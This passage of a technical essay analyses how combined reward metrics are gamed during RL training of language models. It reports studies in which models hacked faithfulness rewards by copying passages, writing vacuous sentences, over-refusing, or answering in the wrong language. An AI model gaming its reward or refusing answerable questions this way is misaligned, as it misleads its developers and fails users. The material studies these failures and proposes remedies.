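
Separate artefacts don't change this threshold if each is equally harmful. The true value $V$ is then $Q_1+Q_2-c(S_1+S_2)$. The composite's covariance with each artefact is 2, so its covariance with $V$ is $2-2c-2c$, which is again negative when $c$ is above 0.5. The threshold is $1/b$ for any number of metrics, including one. At $c=1$ the loss is larger than with a shared artefact, 1.02 instead of 0.79, because selection now favours two harmful features. Goodhart's law therefore still applies to metrics with independent errors.

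Independence does help when only some artefacts are harmful. If $S_1$ is harmful and $S_2$ isn't, the covariance is $2-2c$ and the threshold doubles to 1. An artefact also matters only if it varies among the candidates. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks outputs correctly, so using it for best-of-n does no damage. If all 16 candidates copy equally much, the extra score a check gives for copied text can't affect the choice.

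### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a metric and a goal:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect metric also selects for its error.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone intervenes on the metric, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal.
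- Adversarial: another agent exploits the metric for goals of its own.

In their simplest model of regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus normal noise, and they write that this effect "cannot be avoided". They also describe a metric with an additional cause that its designer has ignored, and the shared artefact is such a cause. As long as the artefact is harmless and normally distributed, it acts as extra noise, so selection still raises quality, but more slowly.

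Regressional Goodhart doesn't explain the losses at $c>0.5$, because there the error is no longer independent of the goal. Those losses would be fairly easy to catch by validating the composite against human ratings, since it already correlates negatively with true value among outputs of the starting policy. Overoptimisation is harder to catch because the composite passes validation and fails later. A linear model with normal variables can't produce that pattern, because its true value moves in the same direction however hard one selects.

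Extremal Goodhart can produce a shared error. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it arises: the metric may rest on a simplified relationship that is accurate only in the range where people observed it, or the relationship may change beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate.

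One change to the model illustrates this. Let the cost of copying grow with its square, so that a moderate amount is best:

$$V=Q_1+Q_2-0.2\,S^2.$$

On the starting policy, the composite with a shared artefact is uncorrelated with $S^2$. It correlates 0.31 with true value, almost the same as without the cost, so validation gives no warning. Now consider outputs whose composite lies $t$ standard deviations above average. Their total quality averages $2t/\sqrt{20}=0.447t$. Their artefact has mean $0.894t$ and variance $1-0.8=0.2$, so $S^2$ averages $0.8t^2+0.2$. The expected true value is therefore

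$$0.447t-0.2\,(0.8t^2+0.2).$$

This peaks at $t=1.4$ and then falls. Beyond $t=3.1$, the outputs are worse than the starting policy's average output. If each metric has its own artefact with the same squared penalty, the decline still happens but starts later, at $t=2.2$.

Gao and colleagues classify the early stage, when their gold score falls below the proxy, as a regressional Goodhart effect, and the gold score's later decline as mainly an extremal one. The linear model also lacks the boundaries that cause a decline in Karwowski and colleagues' geometric account.

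### Properties that no metric measures

In the linear model, selection does not change a property that no metric measures and that is unrelated to the artefact. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that such properties do decline when they draw on the same limited resource as the measured ones. In that paper's model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, but the proxy rewards only $J$ of them. A constraint prevents all the attributes from being high at once, and each has a minimum value.

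If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four attributes may sum to at most 100. If the proxy rewards only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, optimisation gives 7.07 to each rewarded attribute and nothing to the others, for a total value of 14.1. An even split would give 5 to each, for a total of 20.

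Sacrificing omitted attributes can be worthwhile, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it eventually causes a net loss when two conditions hold: at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, and pushing the world a long way in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. A typical reason for the second condition is diminishing returns, where each further gain in a rewarded attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses. Under these conditions, letting the omitted attribute fall further can make the loss arbitrarily large. Unlimited loss probably doesn't apply to a single text, which can be useless or dangerous but not infinitely bad.

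The competition does carry over. In a short answer to the leaflet question, a copied sentence about adult doses takes up space that a statement about children needed. Relevance to the question is then an omitted attribute, and this competition is one way for copying to have the cost $c$. Adding metrics helps only if they cover what was missing, because the result holds for any proxy that leaves out at least one attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, which are to hold the omitted attributes fixed or to revise the proxy repeatedly so that it rewards whatever matters most at the time. Both work in their model under further assumptions, but someone has to know or notice what the proxy leaves out.

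### Correlated features and changing outputs

The model assumes that quality and the artefact are independent, but copied text is often faithful. Suppose the artefact correlates 0.3 with each of the two qualities. The covariance between $C$ and total quality rises from 2 to $2+4\times0.6=4.4$, and the variance of $C$ rises from 20 to $20+2\times4\times0.6=24.8$. Their correlation therefore rises from 0.32 to $4.4/(\sqrt2\sqrt{24.8})=0.62$. The composite looks much better in validation, and in the model, best-of-n selection does improve quality.

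More than half of that covariance, however, comes from the link between copying and quality. Reinforcement learning can break the link by teaching the model to copy where copying doesn't make an answer more faithful. This would be causal Goodhart, because training changes the amount of copying directly instead of selecting among existing texts. Normal distributions also make very large errors rare, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that selection can become harmful when such errors are common enough, even if they are independent of the goal.

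The model also treats $b$ as a fixed property of a metric, although it can change with the texts being scored. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward's reliance on surface features as the coefficients of the best linear fit to its scores on a given set of texts, so another set can give other coefficients. A designer who uses the starting policy's outputs to measure how strongly a check responds to copying may get a different value from the trained policy's outputs.

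Surface features also correlate with one another, so removing one artefact can push optimisation towards another. Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a learned reward, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty, rather than training in general, seems to have caused the changes.

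One paper proves that scores on a fixed set of texts, even if they include the true reward, aren't enough to tell whether a correction succeeded or merely redirected the optimization pressure. None of the 30 published works it reviewed on correcting such biases reported the evidence needed to tell the difference. Its training experiment used one small model and a single learned reward, so it doesn't show how often corrections redirect the pressure when the reward is a sum of metrics.

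## What happens when a model is trained on a faithfulness score

Training on a faithfulness check can teach a model to copy, because the check gives copied wording higher scores. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded them only for faithfulness. Their experiments include no separate language score, but they show which texts score well on a faithfulness check when a model is trained to maximise it. A language score would help only if it penalised those texts.

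### Why copying raises the reward

The reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. A checker model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, estimates the probability that the passages support a sentence, and the sentence counts as supported if that probability is at least 0.5. Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and authored otherwise.

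Take an answer in which a share $\rho$ of the sentences is copied. Let $s_c$ be the share of its copied sentences that the checker accepts, and $s_a$ the share of its authored ones. The authored sentences contribute $(1-\rho)\,s_a$ to the reward and the copied ones $\rho\,s_c$. Adding the two and collecting the terms in $\rho$ gives

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, the reward rises with the share of copied sentences, $\rho$, even when the acceptance rate for authored sentences, $s_a$, stays the same. For the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones before training, so $R=0.847+0.111\rho$. Raising the copied share from one sentence in five to four in five increases the reward from 0.869 to 0.936, although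 the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Copied sentences really are better supported, as the headline experiments by Ladhak and colleagues suggested, so the gap isn't just checker error. In RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with human labels, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. But a copied sentence doesn't show that the model can support what it writes itself, and the prompt had asked for an answer in the model's own words.

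Selection alone has a similar effect. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-reward answer out of eight from an untrained model, the share of copied words rose for every model and dataset they tried.

### What the models learned

The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. A vacuous sentence is an authored sentence that the checker accepts when given the question instead of the passages, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. The vacuous share is the percentage of supported authored sentences that are vacuous. Exact match is the percentage of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the model's answer.

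| Training | Reward | Exact match (%) | Length (words) | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) | Vacuous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

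Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum. The share of copied words nearly doubled, answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and by the end 81.0% of answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Exact match also fell, which is the best evidence of harm because it would matter even to a reader who doesn't mind quotation.

Copying can't account for the whole rise in reward, because at the original acceptance rates an answer made only of copied sentences would score 0.958 on average. Shorter answers probably account for much of the rest, since fewer sentences mean fewer chances of an error.

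Llama-3.1-8B exploited the same reward in a different way. Its share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its answers shrank to fewer than eight words. Its most common sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8, while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%.

Someone who monitored only copying would have considered this run a success. A second faithfulness checker wouldn't have revealed the problem either. MiniCheck-Flan-T5, which was not used in training, accepted 99.8% of the model's authored sentences. A held-out evaluator therefore has to measure something other than support, such as whether the answer contains the requested facts.

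### How each defence moved the problem

The KL penalty held copying at its original level on Qwen3.5-9B, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. On ELI5 and ExpertQA, two harder datasets not used in training, the two Qwen models trained with the penalty refused between 44% and 76% of questions.

Pham and colleagues tried only one penalty strength, $\beta=0.04$, and argue from theory that no other strength would remove the shortcuts. The policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$ is

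$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1 and 2/3. The optimal policy makes the higher-scoring answer about 4,200 times as likely as the other at $\beta=0.04$, but only 2.3 times as likely at $\beta=0.4$. A stronger penalty weakens the preference for a high-scoring copied answer, but it weakens the preference for an equally high-scoring good answer just as much. GRPO also rescales the rewards, so these ratios are only illustrative.

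The copy penalty subtracted $\lambda$ times the share of copied words from the reward. For Qwen3.5-9B, $\lambda$ was 0.071, the gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ on the training questions, so that copying would no longer increase the reward. Copying fell sharply, but the model refused 64.5% of questions and the vacuous share rose to 67.4%. The refusals and the rise in the vacuous share are probably connected, because a checker can accept a stock refusal without any evidence from the passages. Across all models and datasets, 47.2% of refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

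The last row of the table comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of existing answers and trains the model to prefer the one with the higher reward. It also increased copying. When Pham and colleagues restricted the pairs to answers that copied almost equally, copying still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%. One likely reason is that the checker accepts sentences worded like the source more often, even when they aren't exact copies. Among authored, non-vacuous sentences, it accepted 91.4% of the third that most resembled a passage sentence and 74.8% of the third that least resembled one. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in faithfulness, since close paraphrases leave less room for error.

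### Why GRPO reinforces copied sentences

GRPO calculates one advantage for each answer and applies it to every word. Suppose a group contains two answers of three sentences each:

- Answer A has one copied sentence and two grounded ones, meaning authored, non-vacuous sentences that the passages support. Its reward is 1.
- Answer B has two grounded sentences and one unsupported one. Its reward is 2/3.

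The mean reward is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B. Training reinforces the copied sentence in A and discourages both grounded sentences in B. If B had omitted its unsupported sentence, its reward would have been 1, so the reward also favours writing less.

Pham and colleagues measured how often this happens in answers from the untrained models. Among sentences from answers with a nonzero advantage, GRPO would reinforce 72.0% of the copied sentences, 75.5% of the grounded ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones, but only 20.7% of the unsupported authored ones. The signal therefore discourages unsupported claims but barely distinguishes copying from grounded writing.

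### Authored-Sentence Credit

Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the comparison. Each sentence receives a credit that multiplies three tests:

$$r_s=\mathbf{1}[\text{not copied}]\times\mathbf{1}[\text{not vacuous}]\times\phi(p),\qquad \phi(p)=\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\Big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence. The support credit $\phi$ is 0 up to $p=0.5$, 0.26 at $p=0.6$, 0.85 at $p=0.9$ and 1 at $p=1$. Because the tests are multiplied rather than added, strong support can't make up for copying.

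ASC then standardises the credits over all the sentences in the group, across answers, and applies each sentence's advantage to its own words. In the example, suppose the checker is certain about the four grounded sentences, so each earns 1, while the copied and unsupported sentences earn 0. The mean credit is 0.667 and the standard deviation is 0.471. Every grounded sentence, including the two in answer B, gets an advantage of +0.71, and the copied and unsupported sentences get −1.41.

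Pham and colleagues prove that a sentence that fails even one test always receives the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit. The proof covers only how test results affect the advantage, not whether those results are correct, so the copy test could still miss a close paraphrase and the checker could still accept a false claim.

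### Results under held-out evaluators

They trained four models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. MiniCheck-Flan-T5 counted the supported authored sentences in each answer, and this count falls if a model writes less. The table shows averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five datasets. "Sentence reward" also compares sentences with sentences, but gives each one full credit just for being supported.

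| Training | Authored sentences with errors (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.92 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.92 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.09 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.87 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 0.2 |

The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate because the model refuses to answer about four in five questions. ASC is the only method in the table that lowers the error rate while raising the number of supported sentences. Across all 20 model-dataset combinations, it reduced error by a median of 38% and increased supported authored sentences by a median of 46%.

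The sentence reward increased copying, so comparing sentences is not enough on its own to prevent it. In further experiments on Qwen3.5-9B, removing the copy test from ASC raised copying to 33.3%. Keeping all three tests but restoring the answer-level advantage left copying at 25.1%, still below the untrained model. However, this version made more errors on four of the five datasets. Copying therefore seems to depend more on which sentences earn credit, and accuracy more on the sentence-level comparison.

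Human annotators also found an improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, they judged 33.2% of authored sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after ASC, a relative fall of 25%. The automatic judge's scores showed a fall of 38% for the same model and dataset. These scores may overstate the gain, but the gap between the two estimates could be chance because the annotators judged 250 sentences from each version.

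The evidence on overall quality is weaker. Two language model judges rated ASC's answers about as good as the untrained model's, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, and called the rest ties. ASC also answers too readily. Its win rate was only 32.3% on 181 questions that the untrained model had rightly refused. Each competing method was trained only once, and larger models remain untested. ASC also doesn't suit applications that need quotations, where Pham and colleagues note that an ordinary faithfulness reward already works.

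### Earlier experiments

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) had already seen very short outputs under a faithfulness reward in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They trained a model to write a summary that several news articles all support, using a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy as the reward. More than 90% of the resulting summaries had at most two tokens (words or pieces of words). The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so the classifier had no examples from which to learn how to score a nearly empty one.

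High accuracy doesn't prevent such failures. In another experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids, using a million examples. They mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid and made all of these end in 7. No other example ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data from the same distribution. When a generator was trained with the classifier's output as its reward, about 85% of its grids soon ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. Ordinary training on the positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, had produced 74.7% valid grids.

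A similar problem occurred in translation. Annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors, so a word-level reward trained on their labels scored ellipses highly. After training on this reward, the model put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations. In other runs, it overused the word "conduct" or the phrase "in accordance with". These cases are harder to foresee than copying, because a researcher would have no obvious reason to measure how often a translation uses "conduct".

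A faithfulness reward can also work well. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They rewarded summaries that an entailment classifier judged to follow from the article, and added a KL penalty. The share that passed the classifier rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. The model also copied more from the article (coverage rose from 68.9% to 75.0%) and wrote shorter summaries (17.7 words, down from 21.7). But people judged 56.6% of the new summaries fully supported, up from 27.3%, and rated them higher for salience and conciseness.

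The outcomes may differ because the models had different starting points. Roit and colleagues began with a model that made unsupported claims in most of its summaries, so removing them could raise its reward a lot. Qwen3.5-9B already had a reward of 87.1 on ASQA, so real improvement could raise it less. The copied fragments in the BBC summaries also stayed short, with a density below 1, and a one-sentence summary can't become much shorter. Neither study varied these factors separately, so this explanation is a guess.

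### Adding a score for language

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on the sum of a source-based faithfulness check and a perplexity or readability score while tracking how much it copies, though two studies come fairly close.

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, trained a small model to explain its answers to yes-or-no questions. For factuality, they used the probability that a larger language model would call the explanation correct. With this reward alone, the model began to repeat itself. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. They then added a reward for lexical diversity, a score of form alone:

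$$D=\prod_{k=2}^{4}\frac{\text{number of different }k\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of }k\text{-word sequences}}.$$

Ignoring punctuation, the repeated snow leopard sentence scores $\frac{6}{11}\times\frac{6}{10}\times\frac{6}{9}=0.22$. Writing the sentence once scores 1 but still doesn't answer the question. Trained with both rewards, the model produced incomplete explanations. When asked to explain whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it only defined hypothermia. That definition is true and repeats nothing, so neither reward penalizes it. Ramnath and colleagues give examples but don't report how often this happens, and their factuality score checks explanations against general knowledge instead of a source.

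A more systematic test had a less clear result. In *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) trained summarisers on four scores from UniEval: consistency with the source, fluency, coherence and relevance. UniEval is one of the metrics that Ramprasad and Wallace raised by appending source sentences. On news articles, the consistency score of a small model, BART-base, rose from 0.952 to 0.960 and its fluency score from 0.850 to 0.896. Its score on QuestEval, a question-answering metric not used in training, fell from 0.594 to 0.556, but rose slightly on legislative texts. QuestEval also penalises missing information, so shorter summaries could explain the fall on news without any loss of faithfulness.

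The KL penalty gives another indication, because it contains a kind of language score. Writing $H(\pi)$ for the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, the penalised objective is

$$E[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=E[R]+\beta\,E[\log\pi_0(y\mid x)]+\beta H(\pi).$$

The middle term rewards text that the starting model assigns high probability to when the source is in its prompt, much like a perplexity score calculated the same way. This term didn't prevent the shortcuts in Pham and colleagues' experiments. With the penalty, the Qwen models refused more often and the Llama models copied more. A separate perplexity reward could behave differently because it lacks the entropy term and usually averages over length.

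The formula for the faithfulness reward also extends to a pair of scores. Suppose a language score is the average of its values for each sentence, with means of $\ell_c$ for copied and $\ell_a$ for authored sentences. With weight $w$ on faithfulness, copying one more sentence out of $n$ changes the composite by

$$\frac{1}{n}\big[w(s_c-s_a)+(1-w)(\ell_c-\ell_a)\big].$$

With equal weights and Qwen3.5-9B's rates on ASQA, copying still earns a higher reward unless sentences the model writes itself score at least 0.111 higher for language than copied ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If copied text reads better, the language score strengthens the incentive to copy.

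If the model's own prose scores well enough to remove the incentive to copy, the language score acts as a copy penalty, and the experiments with a copy penalty led to refusals and vacuous sentences. A language score is unlikely to penalize either. "A song was released" scores about 97 on the Flesch reading-ease formula, where values above 90 mean very easy text. A one-sentence answer can also satisfy a detailed rubric. In *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a generator of scientific abstracts earned 8 out of 8 for a single sentence that mentioned every required attribute, because the reward checked each attribute separately. To block these shortcuts, at least one component would have to measure whether the text serves its purpose, for example by checking that an answer contains what the question asked for.

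## How the component that varies most takes over

Adding a component that checks an answer's content helps only if it has enough influence on training. Under GRPO, a component's influence depends on both the weight the designer gives it and how widely its scores vary among outputs to the same prompt.

### Spread acts as a hidden weight

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's total, which removes every component's average. If all the answers in a group score between 0.90 and 0.92 for faithfulness, that component can separate two answers by at most 0.02. A readability score that ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 in the same group can separate them by up to 0.6. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the total, which rescales all components equally, so the imbalance remains.

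Ichihara and colleagues state the result as a theorem. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of component $R_i$, with its weight already included, and $\sigma$ that of the total. For a very large group,

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}.$$

The advantage $A$ is the total reward shifted and rescaled, so a component has the same correlation with $A$ as with the total. The component's covariance with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other components.

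If the components are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a total with standard deviation $\sqrt{26}=5.10$, so their correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward accounts for 96% of the variance in the advantage. The designer would have to weight the first reward five times as heavily to give the two equal influence.

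Training can also work against a weak component rather than just ignore it. With two components, the numerator becomes negative when their correlation is below $-\sigma_i/\sigma_j$. For the weaker reward here, that threshold is −0.2. At a correlation of −0.4, the weaker reward's correlation with the advantage is −0.21, so GRPO tends to reinforce outputs that score below average on that reward.

A component can vary widely without being informative. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 options with three rewards. The rewards were based on the same underlying value for each option, but had noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to make the two conflict. The underlying values had a standard deviation of only 1, so the first reward was nearly all noise. It still dominated, and GRPO learned the two more precise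 rewards slowly or not at all.

### A translator that stopped translating

Their translation experiment shows the same effect with real metrics. They trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using as the reward the sum of BLEURT, a learned score for translation accuracy, and jReadability, a Japanese readability score. On the social-media texts in the test set, Llama's translations had a standard deviation of 0.093 on BLEURT and 0.225 on jReadability. If the two scores were uncorrelated, the advantage would have a correlation of 0.38 with BLEURT and 0.92 with jReadability. These correlations are rough estimates, because the standard deviations are across different texts and GRPO compares translations of the same text.

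The table gives the results. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared each trained model's translations with those of its base model. Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO as the remedy.

| Model and training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8 |
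| Sarashina, none | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0 |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0 |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8 |
| Qwen, none | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0 |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8 |

GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT for all three models. In one example, the Llama model trained with GRPO answered with a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese translation. The sentence scored 0.99 for readability, because it contained no difficult Japanese words, and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. A Japanese translation by the MO-GRPO model scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. The English sentence therefore had the higher total, 1.56 to 1.09.

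Something similar happened when they trained Llama to translate into Chinese with a different readability score, whose spread was about ten times BLEURT's. The share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. When they added a large penalty for such outputs to the readability score and trained with GRPO again, the share fell to 1.2% and the win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% that MO-GRPO reached with the same penalty. Most of the damage therefore required both an imbalance and a flaw in the dominant metric, and fixing the flaw helped about as much as restoring the balance.

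Takeover isn't always a net loss. Sarashina's translations lost accuracy under GRPO, but the judge still preferred them to the base model's 66% of the time when considering both accuracy and readability. Takeover was also weaker in larger models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO raised readability slightly without lowering BLEURT.

The win rates need some caution, because under MO-GRPO Qwen's win rate was 88.8% even though its two scores changed by no more than 0.01. The judge must have been responding to something that neither metric captures, and no human evaluation checked whether the outputs had really improved.

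### Normalising each component separately

MO-GRPO standardises each component within the group before adding them:

$$A^{\mathrm{MO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_i)}{\operatorname{std}(R_i)}.$$

Suppose a group contains only the English sentence and the Japanese translation from the example. GRPO gives the English sentence an advantage of +1 and the Japanese one −1. MO-GRPO gives each sentence +1 on one component and −1 on the other, so both total 0 and training no longer favours the English sentence.

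A second theorem gives each component's correlation with the new advantage. For two components whose correlation is $\rho$, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A^{\mathrm{MO}})=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

The standard deviations have dropped out. Uncorrelated rewards each get 0.71, whether their spreads are 1 and 5 or 1 and 500.

The benefit seems to come more from putting the components on a reasonable scale than from recalculating that scale for every group. When Ichihara and colleagues estimated each metric's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed, training didn't sacrifice accuracy either. This is equivalent to choosing better weights in advance. But it takes an extra pass over the data, and the metrics' spreads differ between kinds of text, so weights fitted to news may suit speech less well.

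When two components conflict, giving them equal influence can leave each with very little. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a score for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but a designer who ran the training to improve the model would have gained almost nothing.

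### Different rewards, identical advantages

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) proposes the same normalisation to address a different problem. With two outputs and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, each output's total is 0, 1 or 2. Whether the two totals are (0,1), (0,2) or (1,2), GRPO gives the outputs advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (with the $G-1$ convention for the standard deviation). An output that satisfies both rewards when the other satisfies neither therefore gets the same advantage as one that satisfies only one more reward than the other.

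Standardising each reward first keeps some of this information. With totals of (0,2), the better output gets 0.71 on each reward, or 1.41 overall, while with (0,1) or (1,2) it gets 0.71 overall. Both methods rank the pair the same way, but they differ in how strongly one prompt counts in training compared with another.

Liu and colleagues then standardise the summed advantages over the whole training batch, so their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

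Any method that reduces several rewards to one number loses some information, so their description of GRPO as doing so needs qualifying. In their example, three outputs have rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one component and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each output an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, which is true only of each component separately. The second reward is one minus the first, so with equal weights the standardised values cancel exactly and GDPO's sum is also zero.

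Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates (0,1) from (0,2), but it worked badly when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools. They used a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
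| GRPO without the division | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

The zero may itself be a case of the higher-variance reward taking over. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. When all outputs in a group have the same correctness, ordinary GRPO still gives a full-sized signal for format, because it divides the format differences by the group's small remaining spread. Without that division, the signal from those groups stays small. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

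### Why changing the weights may not help

Liu and colleagues trained models on math problems with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to satisfy. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly full marks on it within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. To protect correctness on the larger 7B model, they lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. These reductions changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by less than 1.5 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

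They attribute this to the difference in difficulty, but standardisation probably contributes too. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the total reward is a constant plus $w$ times the length reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $w$. GDPO keeps the weight but magnifies rare failures. When one answer out of 16 is too long, its standardised length score is −3.87, so it loses 1.94 even at half weight. It is unclear how much the cancellation of $w$ mattered here, because their training used a sampling method that drops some groups whose outputs all score alike.

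Changing the reward worked better. The conditioned length reward gives credit for a short answer only if it is also correct. The table compares the two versions of the reward for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME.

| Training | Length reward | Accuracy (%) | Over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO | Ordinary | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO | Ordinary | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO | Conditioned | 53.3 | 29.2 |
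| GDPO | Conditioned | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With the ordinary reward, both methods made answers shorter but less accurate, though GDPO lost less accuracy. Only GDPO with the conditioned reward beat the original model. The weights also worked as intended under the conditioned reward, and lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of long answers.

The same device could make a language score count only for answers that pass a faithfulness check. It would be less safe there than in mathematics, where an answer can be compared with the known solution. A faithfulness check is itself a proxy, so an output that wrongly passes it would receive both rewards.

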